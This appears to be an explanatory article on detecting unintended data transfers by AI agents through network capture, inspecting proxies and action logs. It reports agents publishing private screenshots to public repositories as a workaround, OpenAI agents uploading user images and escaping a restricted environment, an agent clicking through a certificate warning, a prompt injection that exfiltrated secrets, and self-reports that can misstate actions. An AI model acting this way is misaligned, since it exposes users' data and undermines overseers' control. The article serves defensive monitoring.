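# Monitoring the network traffic and logs of AI agents to detect unintended data transfers to third parties

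## How AI agents come to send data to third parties

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email service. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and move information between business systems. This work requires access to the organisation's data, and often the agent must also act on services that other companies run. It can therefore send personal or confidential data to people who should not have it, whether or not an attacker has tricked it. The two main kinds of evidence for such transfers are the network traffic that leaves the organisation's systems and the logs of what its agents did. Monitoring consists of capturing both, matching one against the other, and identifying the transfers that nobody had permitted.

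A language model by itself only produces text. A program called the harness turns that text into action. It gives the model a task and a list of available tools, and the model produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "send this email to this address". The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and passes the whole conversation back to the model, which then chooses the next step. The programmer Simon Willison describes coding agents similarly, as systems in which a model writes code and tools run and test it in a loop.

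The loop keeps whatever the agent reads early in a task in the conversation, so the model can put it into any later tool call. The harness, or a program it started, handles all network access for the model, and the harness usually writes the log as well.

Outbound traffic, also called egress, is network communication that leaves the organisation's systems. An agent produces a good deal of it in ordinary work by fetching web pages, sending emails, uploading code and writing to other companies' databases. Each of these connections goes to a third party, meaning any recipient outside the organisation, including the vendor of a tool, the company that hosts the language model, and the general public. A vendor with a signed contract is still a third party, even if the contract permits the organisation to send it certain data.

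How much data an agent could send to third parties depends on how much it can reach, which is often everything its user can reach. Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, explains that a coding agent on a laptop runs under the account of the person who started it. It can therefore open any file that person can open, including the keys to live systems stored in the same folders as the code. According to McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, the definitions of "insider threat" used by the US agencies CISA and NIST and by the CERT research centre are based on access rather than intent. An agent with an employee's access therefore fits those definitions.

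### What counts as an unintended transfer

A transfer is unintended when data reaches a third party and neither the user's request nor the organisation's policy called for it. The definition requires neither malice nor harm. A file at a public web address has reached the public even if nobody has downloaded it yet. The definition also excludes some transfers a security team would care about. If an employee has an agent email the client list to a friend, the transfer breaks the organisation's rules but is not unintended, because the employee asked for it.

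Harder cases arise when the user asked for something close to what happened. A developer who asks an agent to send screenshots to a colleague has requested a transfer to that colleague but has not mentioned anyone else. In most known incidents without an attacker, the agent carried out a legitimate request but used a route, or sent data, that nobody had asked for.

Unintended transfers have four main causes:

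- The agent meets an obstacle and finds its own way around it, and the way around exposes data.
- The agent reads more than the task needs and forwards some of the surplus.
- Somebody has hidden instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. This is prompt injection.
- The product sends data out by design, through usage reporting or through its calls to the company that hosts the model.

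Most estimates of how often this happens come from companies that sell protection against it. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data-security vendor Cyera, reviewed more than 7,200 publicly reported AI incidents and verified 344 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which agents had damaged an enterprise. No outside attacker took part in 188 of them (55%). "Damage" covers much besides leaked data, such as deleted systems, and public reports are a skewed sample because quiet failures go unreported. Still, the share of cases without an attacker is a reason to doubt that defences against attackers would be enough.

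In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an AI agent in the previous twelve months, and 82% had agents running in their systems that they had not known about. Of the organisations with incidents, 61% reported data exposure, or about 40% of the whole sample. According to The Paypers, the survey was commissioned by Token Security, a security company, and answered online by 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as an incident, and "data exposure" does not necessarily mean that data reached a third party.

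### Workarounds: the PixelLeak case

The best documented case of agents leaking data without an attacker involves screenshots. On 29 September 2026, the security vendor Glow published *PixelLeak*, an investigation of images that coding agents had placed on GitHub, a site where many developers store and review code. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published openly in more than 900 repositories (project folders). The organisations included a frontier AI lab, one of the largest technology companies, a Fortune 500 travel company and some firms that sell AI security.

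Every case that Glow investigated began with a routine request. A developer asked an agent to change something visible in a piece of software, such as the layout of a page, and to show that the change worked. Developers usually show this by attaching "before" and "after" screenshots to a pull request, the page where colleagues review a proposed change before accepting it. GitHub lets people attach images there through the browser, but coding agents work from the command line, which has no equivalent feature. The agents could take screenshots and open a pull request, but they had no ordinary way to attach the screenshots to it.

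Many agents instead created a second, public repository, uploaded the screenshots there, and linked to them from the private pull request. The reviewers saw the screenshots and the task was complete, but anyone else who found the public repository could see them too.

Some of the contents were sensitive. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen, and the agent put screenshots showing a utility company's billing records in a public repository under the developer's personal GitHub account. At a financial services firm, the images showed the internal console for treasury and settlement and a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client, and two recordings walked through the system for moving money.

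Glow reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model. It asked the agent to change the colour of the header in a private copy of the game Minesweeper and show the result. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that GitHub loads images for a pull request through an intermediary server that does not log in, so any image stored in the private repository would appear broken. It also had to keep stray files out of the project. It concluded from these two constraints that the images had to be stored elsewhere, and wrote, "so I created a new public repo". In the passage that Glow printed, the agent treats the project's privacy as a technical reason why images fail to load and does not consider who else might see them.

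That is one demonstration on a toy project, and Glow's statement that the reasoning is representative of many affected organisations is based on its own reading of the cases. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, attributes all the totals to Glow and notes that Glow did not name the organisations, so outsiders can do little to check the count. The figures also don't give a rate, because nobody has counted the agents that met the same obstacle and stopped to ask. The mechanism is easier to accept than the totals, since it depends on a known limit of GitHub and anyone with a coding agent can try it.

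The workaround also spread through a shared tool and, at one firm, through imitation. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations were running gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, the agent itself had found the program and used it to get past the limit. Glow traced more than 100 public accounts that leaked internal work through gitshot, four of them belonging to employees of a single payments company. The imitation occurred at a software vendor, where agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent loads for similar tasks, to use on every development ticket. They then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with written summaries of features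 that were weeks or months from release.

A saved skill makes unintended transfers harder to spot because the agent repeats them routinely. An alert reviewer might notice the first upload to a new public repository because it is unusual, but after a week of similar uploads on every ticket, they look like the team's normal practice.

The companies had not noticed the images because, in 93% of cases, they sat in a repository that an employee had created under their own username. The agents ran on employees' laptops with employees' logins, and a login that can write to the company's repositories can often create personal ones as well. A security team that audited only the company's own GitHub account would therefore have missed these images. The manufacturer's billing images were still online when Glow wrote to the company. Glow advises organisations to start from the list of people who contribute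 to their private code, including those who have since left, and to check less visible places such as software releases, because images attached to a release do not appear in the repository's list of files. A filter on network destinations would not have caught the uploads either, since software companies have to let their developers reach GitHub and such a filter does not check what is sent there.

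Four days before Glow's report, OpenAI disclosed a similar problem with its own agents. It had identified 53 instances in which agents in its training and testing systems took images that people had given to ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting sites, under links that were not publicly listed (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). OpenAI had persuaded the hosting companies to remove most of the images, but some were still up when Mills reported the incidents. Mills does not say why the agents made each upload, but OpenAI places the episode in a wider pattern of models using misaligned strategies to get through difficult tasks. It began to examine that pattern after its agents escaped a restricted environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face, an incident it disclosed in July.

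The OpenAI case is far smaller than PixelLeak, but the evidence for it is in one respect better, because OpenAI was reporting its own failure and had nothing to sell by doing so. The case also shows that even a developer with full access to an agent's records can need a long time to learn what the agent sent. OpenAI expected that a full investigation might take months. Conrad Stosz, a researcher at Transluce, told Axios that the same thing could plausibly happen at a business, with an agent revealing sensitive information while carrying out an employee's ordinary instruction.

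### Reading and forwarding more than the task needs

An agent can send too much data even when it has met no obstacle. Coding assistants read a whole project to understand it, and the project usually contains configuration files with live passwords and access tokens. Endor Labs, a software-security vendor, describes how an assistant writing code that needs a token can copy in a working one from its context. Developers normally protect configuration files by naming them in an ignore list, which tells their tools to leave those files out when sharing or publishing the project. The list doesn't cover a token copied into a different file, so the token goes out with the rest of the code.

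Commits (saved sets of changes) that Claude Code co-authored in 2025 leaked secrets at roughly double the baseline rate across public GitHub, according to GitGuardian figures reported in Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*. The article attributes this more to speed than to one careless assistant, since people who produce code faster also create and test credentials faster. The comparison cannot separate that effect from the copying that Endor Labs describes. People who use coding agents may also differ from those who do not in experience or in the kind of project they publish.

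Passwords can be counted because they have recognisable formats. If an agent exposed customer records in the same way, it would be harder to detect. When an agent looks up one account and receives three, all three stay in its conversation, and a summary it writes an hour later can include details from any of them.

### Hidden instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, email or support ticket, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data in the same conversation and cannot reliably tell them apart.

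Heaton describes a demonstration by the security firm Adversa AI against GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI. The researchers asked the agent to read a web page while it was in a mode that carries out steps without asking for approval. The page contained scrambled instructions and the means to unscramble them. The agent decoded the instructions, followed them, and sent a file of production secrets to the researchers' server 28 seconds later. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had been sent. Success depended on the agent's underlying model. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, and two others refused. Users who leave model selection on automatic do not see which model is running. GitHub declined to class the finding as a vulnerability.

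The data an injected instruction can extract depends on the agent's access, so this cause is closely related to the previous one. GitGuardian writes that in the incident known as GitLost, an injection started the attack and excessive access determined what the attacker could reach. An agent uses its permissions for whoever influences its instructions, and that person doesn't need a password. An investigator who checks the login on a leaked file will therefore find the employee whose agent sent it, who may not have known about the transfer.

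### Flows built into the product

Some data leaves as a normal part of how the software works, and the largest such flow is the conversation itself. When an outside company hosts the model, the harness sends that company the conversation at every turn of the loop. The conversation includes each document and database record the agent has read so far, so the company receives this data before the agent does anything with it.

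Organisations usually accept this transfer when they buy the product, which makes it part of policy. It is unintended when it results from a default setting and nobody at the organisation decided to allow it. The ChatGPT images show how much defaults can matter. They came from people whose conversations OpenAI could use for training because they had not opted out. Business data was excluded unless an administrator had opted in.

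A second built-in flow is telemetry, the usage data that software reports to its maker or to an analytics company hired by the maker. In November 2025 an attacker copied a dataset from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on the website for its developer product. OpenAI told its customers in a notice, reposted as *Open AI Third-party security incident*, that the dataset held limited identifying and analytics information about their accounts, but no chats, passwords or keys. The breach exposed details of customers who had dealt only with OpenAI. It involved a website rather than an agent, but sending usage data to an outside analytics company is common in software of every kind.

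The harness can also save sensitive data in a file that someone later publishes. In November 2026, several outlets reported on an investigation by the security firm Apiiro into a feature of Claude Code. The agent asks for approval before running a command, and if the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the harness records the approval in a settings file inside the project. If the command contained a password, so does the file, and anyone who publishes the project on GitHub with that file included also publishes the password.

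Reports disagree on how many secrets were exposed. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 secrets in those settings files and another 1,160 in project histories, shared settings and saved chat transcripts. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of public copies of the file. Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026) reports 2,539 distinct secrets across 1,994 repositories. These reports support little more precision than "more than two thousand". The passwords were sent in ordinary uploads of code, possibly long after the approval, and the model never chose to send them. Searching the agent's log for a suspicious tool call would therefore find nothing.

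### An example: the support agent

A hypothetical company can illustrate how monitoring would work. It runs a customer-support agent that handles 2,000 tickets a day. The company keeps its billing records in its own database, rents its ticketing system from an outside service, and uses a language model hosted by another outside company. For each ticket, the agent looks up the customer's billing record and posts a short summary to the ticketing service for the support staff to read.

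Suppose a customer writes to ask why a card payment went through twice. The work then runs as follows:

1. The harness fetches the ticket from the ticketing service.
2. It sends the ticket to the model provider. The model replies with a tool call asking for the customer's billing record, and the harness runs that lookup inside the company.
3. It sends the conversation, now with the billing record in it, back to the provider. The model replies with a tool call to post a summary.
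4. The harness posts the summary to the ticketing service.
5. It tells the model that the post succeeded, sending the whole conversation once more, and the model ends the task.

Each numbered step makes one outbound request, and the billing lookup makes none because it stays inside the company's network. At five requests per ticket and 2,000 tickets a day, the agent makes 10,000 requests daily, or one every eight or nine seconds on average. Of these, 6,000 go to the model provider and 4,000 to the ticketing service, both of which the company has approved.

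On one ticket, the agent looks up the customer by surname and gets two results. The model summarizes the double payment but includes the wrong customer's phone number and payment history. The harness posts the summary with valid credentials to the usual address, in a message of the usual length. The agent takes each of these steps 2,000 times a day, but this transfer is unintended because neither the user's question about their own bill nor the company's policy on summarizing the ticket holder's account called for the second customer's details.

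Surplus reading causes the leak in this version, but each of the other causes could produce a leak from the same ticket. The customer's message might contain a hidden instruction to include details of another account. The ticketing service might reject a long payment history, and the agent might then put the history on a public file-sharing site and post the link, much as the coding agents did with their screenshots. Or the harness might send the text of every tool call to its maker as telemetry, so that even a correct summary would reach a company that didn't need it. An investigator has to establish which of these happened before choosing a fix. Surplus reading calls for a stricter lookup, a hidden instruction for more suspicion of ticket text, a rejected payment history for an approved way to attach long records, and telemetry for a changed setting.

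They also have to find every copy of the second customer's record, which was in three of that day's 10,000 requests. The record went to the model provider at step 3 and to the ticketing service at step 4. It went to the model provider again at step 5 because the harness sends the full conversation at each turn.

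## Capturing what an agent sends over the network

The support agent's 10,000 daily requests can leave traces at several points between the program that makes them and the company that receives them. TLS, the encryption that secures ordinary websites, protects almost all of these requests, so most of these points show that a request took place but not what it contained. An organisation cannot capture traffic after it has passed, so it has to decide in advance where to record if it hopes to find the second customer's phone number.

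### Where outbound traffic is visible

Flow records are the cheapest source. Routers, firewalls and cloud platforms can write one for every connection, listing the two network addresses, the port numbers, the start and end times, and the number of bytes sent each way. The records take up little space and cover every machine on the network, including those that nobody knew were running an agent. But they identify the recipient only by a numerical address, which unrelated services can share if they use the same content-delivery network (a company that serves other companies' websites from its own machines). Programs also tend to reuse an open connection, so one record may cover dozens of requests.

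Before a program connects to a service by name, it requests the matching address from a domain name system (DNS) server, and the organisation can log that request. The log records the machine, the name and the time. It doesn't show whether the machine then connected, and repeat connections add no entry while the machine still has the address stored. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) could attribute a connection to a model provider behind a shared content-delivery network only during the one to five minutes that a Windows computer kept the lookup in its cache. If a program sends encrypted lookups to an outside DNS server, the organisation's DNS log has no record of them.

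A proxy is an intermediary through which programs connect to the outside network. The simplest kind forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it. For each connection, it records the destination's name, which the program usually sends in clear text during setup. The organisation can also use the proxy to block unwanted connections. However, many recipients can share one name, as the private and public repositories on GitHub did in the PixelLeak case.

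An inspecting proxy decrypts outbound traffic, examines it and encrypts it again. It can record the full address of each request, the login that came with it, and the text or files inside.

Probes on the agent's machine can add the name of the program responsible for a connection. On Linux they often use eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the operating system's kernel to observe what processes do. An eBPF probe can record which process opened a connection and what started that process, and so distinguish an upload by the harness from one by a command-line tool that the agent launched. A probe attached to the machine's encryption library can also copy data just before it is encrypted. This copying is fragile because the probe has to fit the library, and many programs carry their own version. An agent with administrator rights could also remove the probe.

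None of these methods captures what an agent sends to websites when it runs on its provider's servers. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner and Browserbase Director among the agents that work in a cloud-hosted browser. The pages such an agent opens and the forms it fills in travel between the provider and the website, while the employee's laptop exchanges traffic only with the provider. The organisation therefore depends on whatever records the provider keeps and is willing to share.

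The table traces the single POST request in which the support agent sent the wrong customer's details to the ticketing service. The times and sizes are invented. The harness opens a new connection for this request.

| Observation point | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flow record | At 10:42:07 the support server sent 4,100 bytes to 203.0.113.20, port 443, and received 5,300 | The service's name, the program, the contents |
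| DNS log | At 10:41:52 the support server looked up the ticketing service's name | Whether it connected and what it sent; there is no entry if the answer was still in the cache |
| Proxy that reads only the name | At 10:42:07 the support server connected to the ticketing service | The ticket, the login, the contents |
| Inspecting proxy | A request to add a comment to ticket 58213, the harness's login token, and the whole summary with the phone number and payment history | Which program on the server sent it, unless the proxy also runs there |
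| Probe on the support server | The harness process opened the connection; the summary too, if the probe fits the encryption library | Anything sent from another machine |
| Provider's records, if the provider ran the agent | Whichever tool calls the provider logs | Everything else; the company's own network carries no such request |

An investigator can read the phone number in the decrypted request and in the copy made before encryption, but neither shows whose number it is. To learn that it belongs to somebody else, the investigator has to match the request to the agent's log, which contains the ticket and the result of the billing lookup.

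### How an inspecting proxy decrypts traffic

TLS exists to prevent interception, so an inspecting proxy works only if the organisation changes what its own machines trust. When a program connects to a service, the service presents a certificate, a file that ties its name to an encryption key and carries the signature of a certificate authority. The program accepts the certificate if it has that authority on its list of trusted ones. Whoever administers the machine can add the organisation's own authority to the list, and the exchange then runs like this:

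1. The harness asks the proxy for a connection to the ticketing service.
2. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the ticketing service and checks the service's real certificate.
3. The proxy makes a substitute certificate in the ticketing service's name and signs it with the organisation's authority.
4. The harness finds that authority on its trusted list and sets up an encrypted connection with the proxy.
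5. The harness sends the summary. The proxy decrypts it, examines it, encrypts it again and passes it to the ticketing service, then handles the reply the same way in reverse.

The harness never receives the real certificate, so it relies on the proxy to carry out step 2 properly. A proxy that skipped the check could connect the agent to an impostor.

Some software rejects the substitute certificate, often because it uses its own list of trusted authorities instead of the operating system's. Several programming languages and some browsers do this, and an administrator has to add the organisation's authority to each one's list. Coding agents make this harder because they install tools and start containers (isolated environments with their own files), any of which may have a fresh list. Other programs use certificate pinning, which means that the developer has built in the expected certificate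 or key and the program accepts no other. Pinning protects users against interception by anyone, including their employer. Interception also fails when a service requires a certificate from the client, because the proxy doesn't have the client's private key.

The organisation must then reconfigure the program, do without it, or exempt the destination from decryption and give up reading the traffic sent there. It also has to block direct connections at the firewall, since a program can ignore its proxy setting. Flow records lack detail, but they help detect this because a connection that appears in them but not in the proxy's log has bypassed the proxy.

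An agent may also try to get past a certificate error by itself. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices* summarises tests by Ukani and colleagues in which one agent reached a site after its model clicked through the browser's warning about a certificate that no authority had signed. A coding agent could similarly turn off certificate checks to get a download working. The proxy could still read the traffic, but the agent would accept an impostor's certificate on any connection that didn't pass through the proxy.

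A more general objection to decryption is that it creates a new store of secrets and a new point of failure. The support agent's harness sends the billing record to the model provider twice per ticket, so a proxy that saved everything would store 4,000 copies of billing records a day, plus 2,000 summaries and the login tokens for both outside services. A thief who obtained the authority's private key could impersonate any website to every machine that trusts that authority. When the proxy fails, either the agent stops or its traffic goes out unexamined.

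An organisation can decrypt traffic without keeping it. The proxy can examine each request in memory and save only the destination, the size, a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents and any alert. When something looks wrong, it can keep the full text for a few days. It can delete login tokens before writing anything to disk. Each agent's machine can have its own certificate authority, which limits the damage a stolen key can do, and a second proxy can take over if the first fails.

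This answers most of the objection when an agent runs on its own server and contacts two companies. It also limits later investigations, because an investigator can use a fingerprint to confirm that a known text was sent, but not to recover an unknown one. The answer is weaker for an employee's laptop, where the same proxy would also decrypt traffic about the person's banking and medical appointments unless the organisation could confine it to the agent's programs.

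### Tying each destination to a program

If an organisation permits destinations for a whole machine, every program on it may contact all of them. For example, if the harness may contact the ticketing service, so may a script that the agent has just written. A proxy running on the same machine can apply stricter rules that limit each program, identified by its file path, to specific destinations.

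When a connection arrives, the proxy looks up its source port in the operating system's table of open connections to find the process that opened it, then checks which program file that process is running. For more security, the proxy can also compare the file's hash with an approved one, so that an agent cannot put a different program at the same path. The proxy makes the outside connection only if a rule allows that program to reach that destination.

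The support agent needs two rules, which let the harness contact the model provider and the ticketing service. Suppose the ticketing service rejects a long payment history and the agent starts an upload tool to put it on a public file-sharing site. The proxy blocks the upload because no rule covers the tool or the site. It would also block the tool from contacting the ticketing service, because only the harness is allowed to do that.

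The method has trouble telling apart programs written in the same interpreted language, such as Python or JavaScript, because the operating system reports the interpreter's file for all of them. If the harness is such a program, a script that the agent writes in the same language also matches the harness's rule. An operator can solve much of this problem by running the agent's scripts under a separate user account and checking the account as well as the file. A proxy elsewhere on the network has no access to the machine's table, so it has to issue each program its own password or certificate, which other programs on the machine may be able to read.

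Such rules would also have allowed the PixelLeak uploads to GitHub. A proxy that decrypts traffic could limit the developers' tools to the company's own repositories or block requests to create public ones. But it would still check only where the data goes, not what it contains, so it could not determine whether a transfer was permitted.

### What interception found in browser assistants

The most detailed public use of an inspecting proxy on AI products is an audit by Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), *Big Help or Big Brother?*. It examines AI assistants installed as Chrome extensions, which summarise pages and answer questions about them. The version published in August 2025 covers nine assistants, listed in UC Davis' article of the same name: Monica, Sider, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, HARPA AI, TinaMind and Copilot. The counts below come from the preprint, which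 includes a tenth, Wiseone. The ten had between 30,000 and 4 million installations each.

The researchers ran the open-source proxy mitmproxy on a dedicated laptop and added its certificate to Chrome's list of trusted authorities. They tested each of ten assistants on 20 websites, for a total of 200 experiments, and began each experiment with a fresh browser profile. Ten of the sites were public and ten were private, such as a health portal, an email account and a tax site. On each site, they asked the assistant to summarize the page and then asked a question about its contents.

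Vekaria and colleagues classified captured requests as first-party if they went to the assistant maker's domain and third-party if they went anywhere else. For a company whose employee installs one of these extensions, the maker is a third party too. The researchers also separated foreground from background flows. An extension has a component called a service worker that runs apart from the page, and they recognised its requests by a header containing the extension's identifier.

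Most of the data went to the assistants' makers. All but one of the assistants sent requests to the maker's server, which then called a language model. The exception, ChatGPT for Google, sent questions straight from the browser to ChatGPT. Harpa collected the full code of the page on all 20 sites, although its Chrome store page stated that it did not collect user data. Merlin was the only assistant that also collected what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the US tax authority's refund page. Harpa and Copilot stored the user's entire chat history in the browser and sent it with every new question.

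Smaller amounts of data went to analytics companies, partly through background traffic. Merlin's service worker loaded a Google Analytics script, and the user's question went to Google word for word. Sider and Merlin also sent Google Analytics identifiers for the user, and TinaMind sent user and chat identifiers to a related Google address. According to the researchers, shared cookies could link TinaMind's identifiers to the person's activity on other Google services. The service workers of Harpa and MaxAI sent the address of the page the user was viewing to Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI had also used.

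A log of destination names would have shown that these browsers contacted Google Analytics, as they do on many ordinary websites. Decryption was needed to see whether the traffic contained a visit count or a user's question. The proxy could not follow data beyond the makers' servers, so the audit cannot show what the makers passed on to model companies or anyone else.

When asked for a summary, Perplexity's extension instead sent the page's address. Perplexity's server then fetched the page without the user's login, so it could not obtain private pages. The researchers triggered every assistant by hand on pages they had chosen, so their results show what each product could send in early 2025, not how much it sent in ordinary use.

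### Later studies of chatbots and browser agents

Two later studies cover related products, though neither repeats the traffic audit for AI browsers. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) captured the traffic of 20 popular chatbot websites while entering a single prompt, "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen shared information with at least one third party, and 15 passed on the conversation's web address or identifier. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both sides of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what appears on a visitor's screen so the site's owner can replay it. Genspark also included the full prompt in a request to Google Maps. The researchers found no conversation text or identity data going to third parties in the private modes that some chatbots offered.

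Some of the analytics traffic went to the chatbot's own domain. Microsoft's Copilot sent Clarity data to an address under Copilot's domain, and ChatGPT's site received requests with fields belonging to the analytics services Datadog and Statsig. A proxy that recorded only domain names would have logged both as ordinary use of the chatbot. The capture doesn't show whether OpenAI passed those fields on to the two companies. Jazlan and colleagues counted such requests as first-party, so their count of 17 chatbots includes only those whose sharing was visible from the browser.

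Ukani and colleagues found 30 privacy vulnerabilities in eight browser agents, which click and type on websites by themselves, with at least one in each product. They used documentation, source code and purpose-built websites instead of capturing traffic. In one test, they asked agents to find the cheapest shoes in a small online catalogue where one of the linked pages showed its price only after the visitor gave an email address.

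Because the researchers ran the websites, they could record what arrived even when the agent's browser was in the provider's cloud. Help Net Security reports that three agents gave personal information the task didn't require, and three gave it when a site withheld content until they did. One tried to submit a credit card number. An organisation could test a cloud agent this way before letting employees use it, but the sites that receive data in actual use do not report what they receive. Seven of the eight agents also ran their model on outside servers, so details of every page they visited went to the provider.

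The blog post *comet privacy* reports a smaller test of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The tester turned off every privacy setting and opened a personal website without using the assistant. An inspecting proxy showed that Comet had sent the site's address to Perplexity with a request for search suggestions. The result was the same on a version from June 2026. This is one person's observation, although anyone with a similar proxy can repeat it. Perplexity's extension had been the most private in the 2025 audit, so an organisation cannot assume that one product's result holds for another from the same vendor.

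### What packet sizes and timing reveal

Encryption hides the contents of traffic but not its timing or volume. An agent generating an image sends some text, pauses, then sends a large burst of data, while a plain conversation produces a fairly even flow. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tested how much an eavesdropper between a user and an agent could infer from such patterns. They wrote prompts that made each agent use its main functions, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained a neural network on the number of packets and the volume of data in each short time slice.

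The network distinguished 50 agents with an F1 score of 0.866 and five types of behaviour with a score of 0.924. F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Both scores come from a closed-world test, in which all the traffic belonged to agents in the training data. When Zhang and colleagues added agents that were not in the training data, the median score stayed above 0.80.

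They then tried to infer a user's occupation from the agents that person used. With three guesses among 12 occupational groups, they were right for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations with high exposure to language models, and for 58.9% across all occupations. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time if the groups were equally common. For 49 real participants, accuracy was 69.1%.

A security team could use the same signals to look for agents without reading anyone's messages. *ANT* (2026) offers a dataset for this, recorded on the user's side of the connection. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Code harness, running a DeepSeek model, answered a question, and bursts of traffic appeared near the start of each new type of action.

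These methods can identify an agent, its current activity, or a broad topic, as when regular use of a diagnosis agent suggests a medical subject. They cannot identify which personal data the agent sent. If the support agent writes two summaries of equal length, one with the ticket holder's phone number and one with a stranger's, the encrypted traffic looks the same. At best, size and timing could reveal an unusual volume, such as a batch of screenshots from an agent that normally sends short text. The scores are also for traffic between users and agents. Traffic from an agent to a ticketing service or a code host has different patterns, so a classifier would need new training data.

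### Finding agents that nobody approved

An organisation can route an agent's traffic through a proxy only if it knows about the agent, and most respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had agents they had not known about. Canale and Soulis explain that network records alone are a poor way to find such agents, because the records don't show which process opened a connection and they miss laptops that are off the company network. An agent may also reach its model through a reseller or a relay with an innocuous name, and switching to one often requires changing only one setting. If the model runs on the laptop, the agent can reach it without an outside connection, although the agent's tools can still send data out.

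Watching for typical agent behaviour on the laptop works no better by itself. An ordinary program that installs software packages stays connected to an outside server and starts commands, just as an agent does. Canale and Soulis call such a program the agent's behavioural twin, meaning the same program connected to a service that isn't AI. Their open-source tool, Agent Detector, therefore checks connections against a catalogue of 184 entries for language-model services. It combines the result with evidence from installed software, configuration files and Windows' record of what has run. It scans every hour and doesn't read content or block anything. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge.

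The test of Agent Detector ran five times on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. Two simple rules based on behaviour wrongly flagged every behavioural twin, meaning non-agent software that behaves like an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of the twins and, in most runs, found every agent. The test is too small to show how well the tool would work across a company, as the paper acknowledges, but it supports the paper's claim that behaviour alone cannot separate agents from similar software.

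Agent Detector's main weakness was timing. An agent that worked intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans in a working day would have about a 96% chance of catching such an agent at least once, but an agent that runs for only a few minutes may run entirely between scans. Agent Detector also missed agents that used relays it had no record of, and agents inside WSL 2, the Linux environment that many developers run on Windows.

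## Recording what an agent does

An action log is the record of an agent's tool calls, their arguments and results, and any approvals. For example, captured traffic can show that a support agent sent a phone number to a ticketing service at 10:42. The action log should show which billing records the agent had read by then, and therefore whose number it was.

### Who writes the log

The harness, which carries out the agent's tool calls, writes most action logs. It can store each request with its result and record who approved it, but it cannot log the actions of programs it starts in the same way. If a coding agent runs a script from the command line, the harness can record the command but not the uploads the script makes.

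Some organisations put a separate server, called a tool gateway, between their agents and the tools. Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools. A gateway can log the calls of every agent that uses it, and an agent without access to that server cannot edit the entries. But calls to tools that run on the agent's own machine, such as the command line, bypass the gateway. The harness may log a gateway call only as a web request to the gateway's address, without the tool's name, so an investigator may need both logs to follow one call.

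The outside ticketing service also keeps a log, which can record which login added which comment and when. This is an independent record, meaning one written by a component that neither the agent nor its harness controls. However, the service's operator chooses which fields to keep and for how long, and the log doesn't show which step of the agent's work led to the comment. If an agent uploads a file to a public site under an account it created, the company may be unable to obtain that site's records.

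### Why the agent's own account is not a log

The support agent ends by reporting that it posted a summary of the double payment. The model generates this message from the conversation, and nothing checks it against what the harness did. The message can leave out a step or describe a failed call as a success, and it cannot include uploads that a script made without reporting them to the model. A prompt injection that causes a transfer can also instruct the agent not to mention it.

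The tool calls in the conversation are better evidence, but they show only what the model requested. The harness may have blocked a call or run it twice.

An agent's recorded reasoning can still help to find a cause. In Glow's laboratory test, it showed why the agent had created a public repository, which a list of commands would not have explained. Proof that an upload took place has to come from a log entry that software wrote while carrying out the upload.

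### Events that matter for data transfers

An investigator tracing a transfer needs log entries for what the agent read as well as what it sent. The support agent's mistake began when the billing lookup returned two customers, which an entry containing only the search term would not show. The investigator also needs a record of calls to the model provider, because these also send the billing record outside the company. A log limited to tool calls omits them.

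Retries can create extra copies. If the ticketing service stores a comment but its reply gets lost, the harness may post the comment again, leaving the company with two copies to delete. An earlier attempt can also change how an auditor should interpret a later one. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries customer records and tries to send an email. A policy check blocks the email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the check.

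The log entry for an approval should include what the approver saw, because a person who agreed to "post summary" without seeing the text did not knowingly approve sharing a phone number in it.

When agents delegate work, each log entry needs an identifier for the call that led to it. For example, a person may ask one agent for a report, and that agent may pass part of the work to another, which calls an outside service. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), the software that decides whether to permit a request typically reduces such a chain to its most recent caller. If the log also keeps only that caller, it identifies the agent that contacted the service but not the person or agent behind the request.

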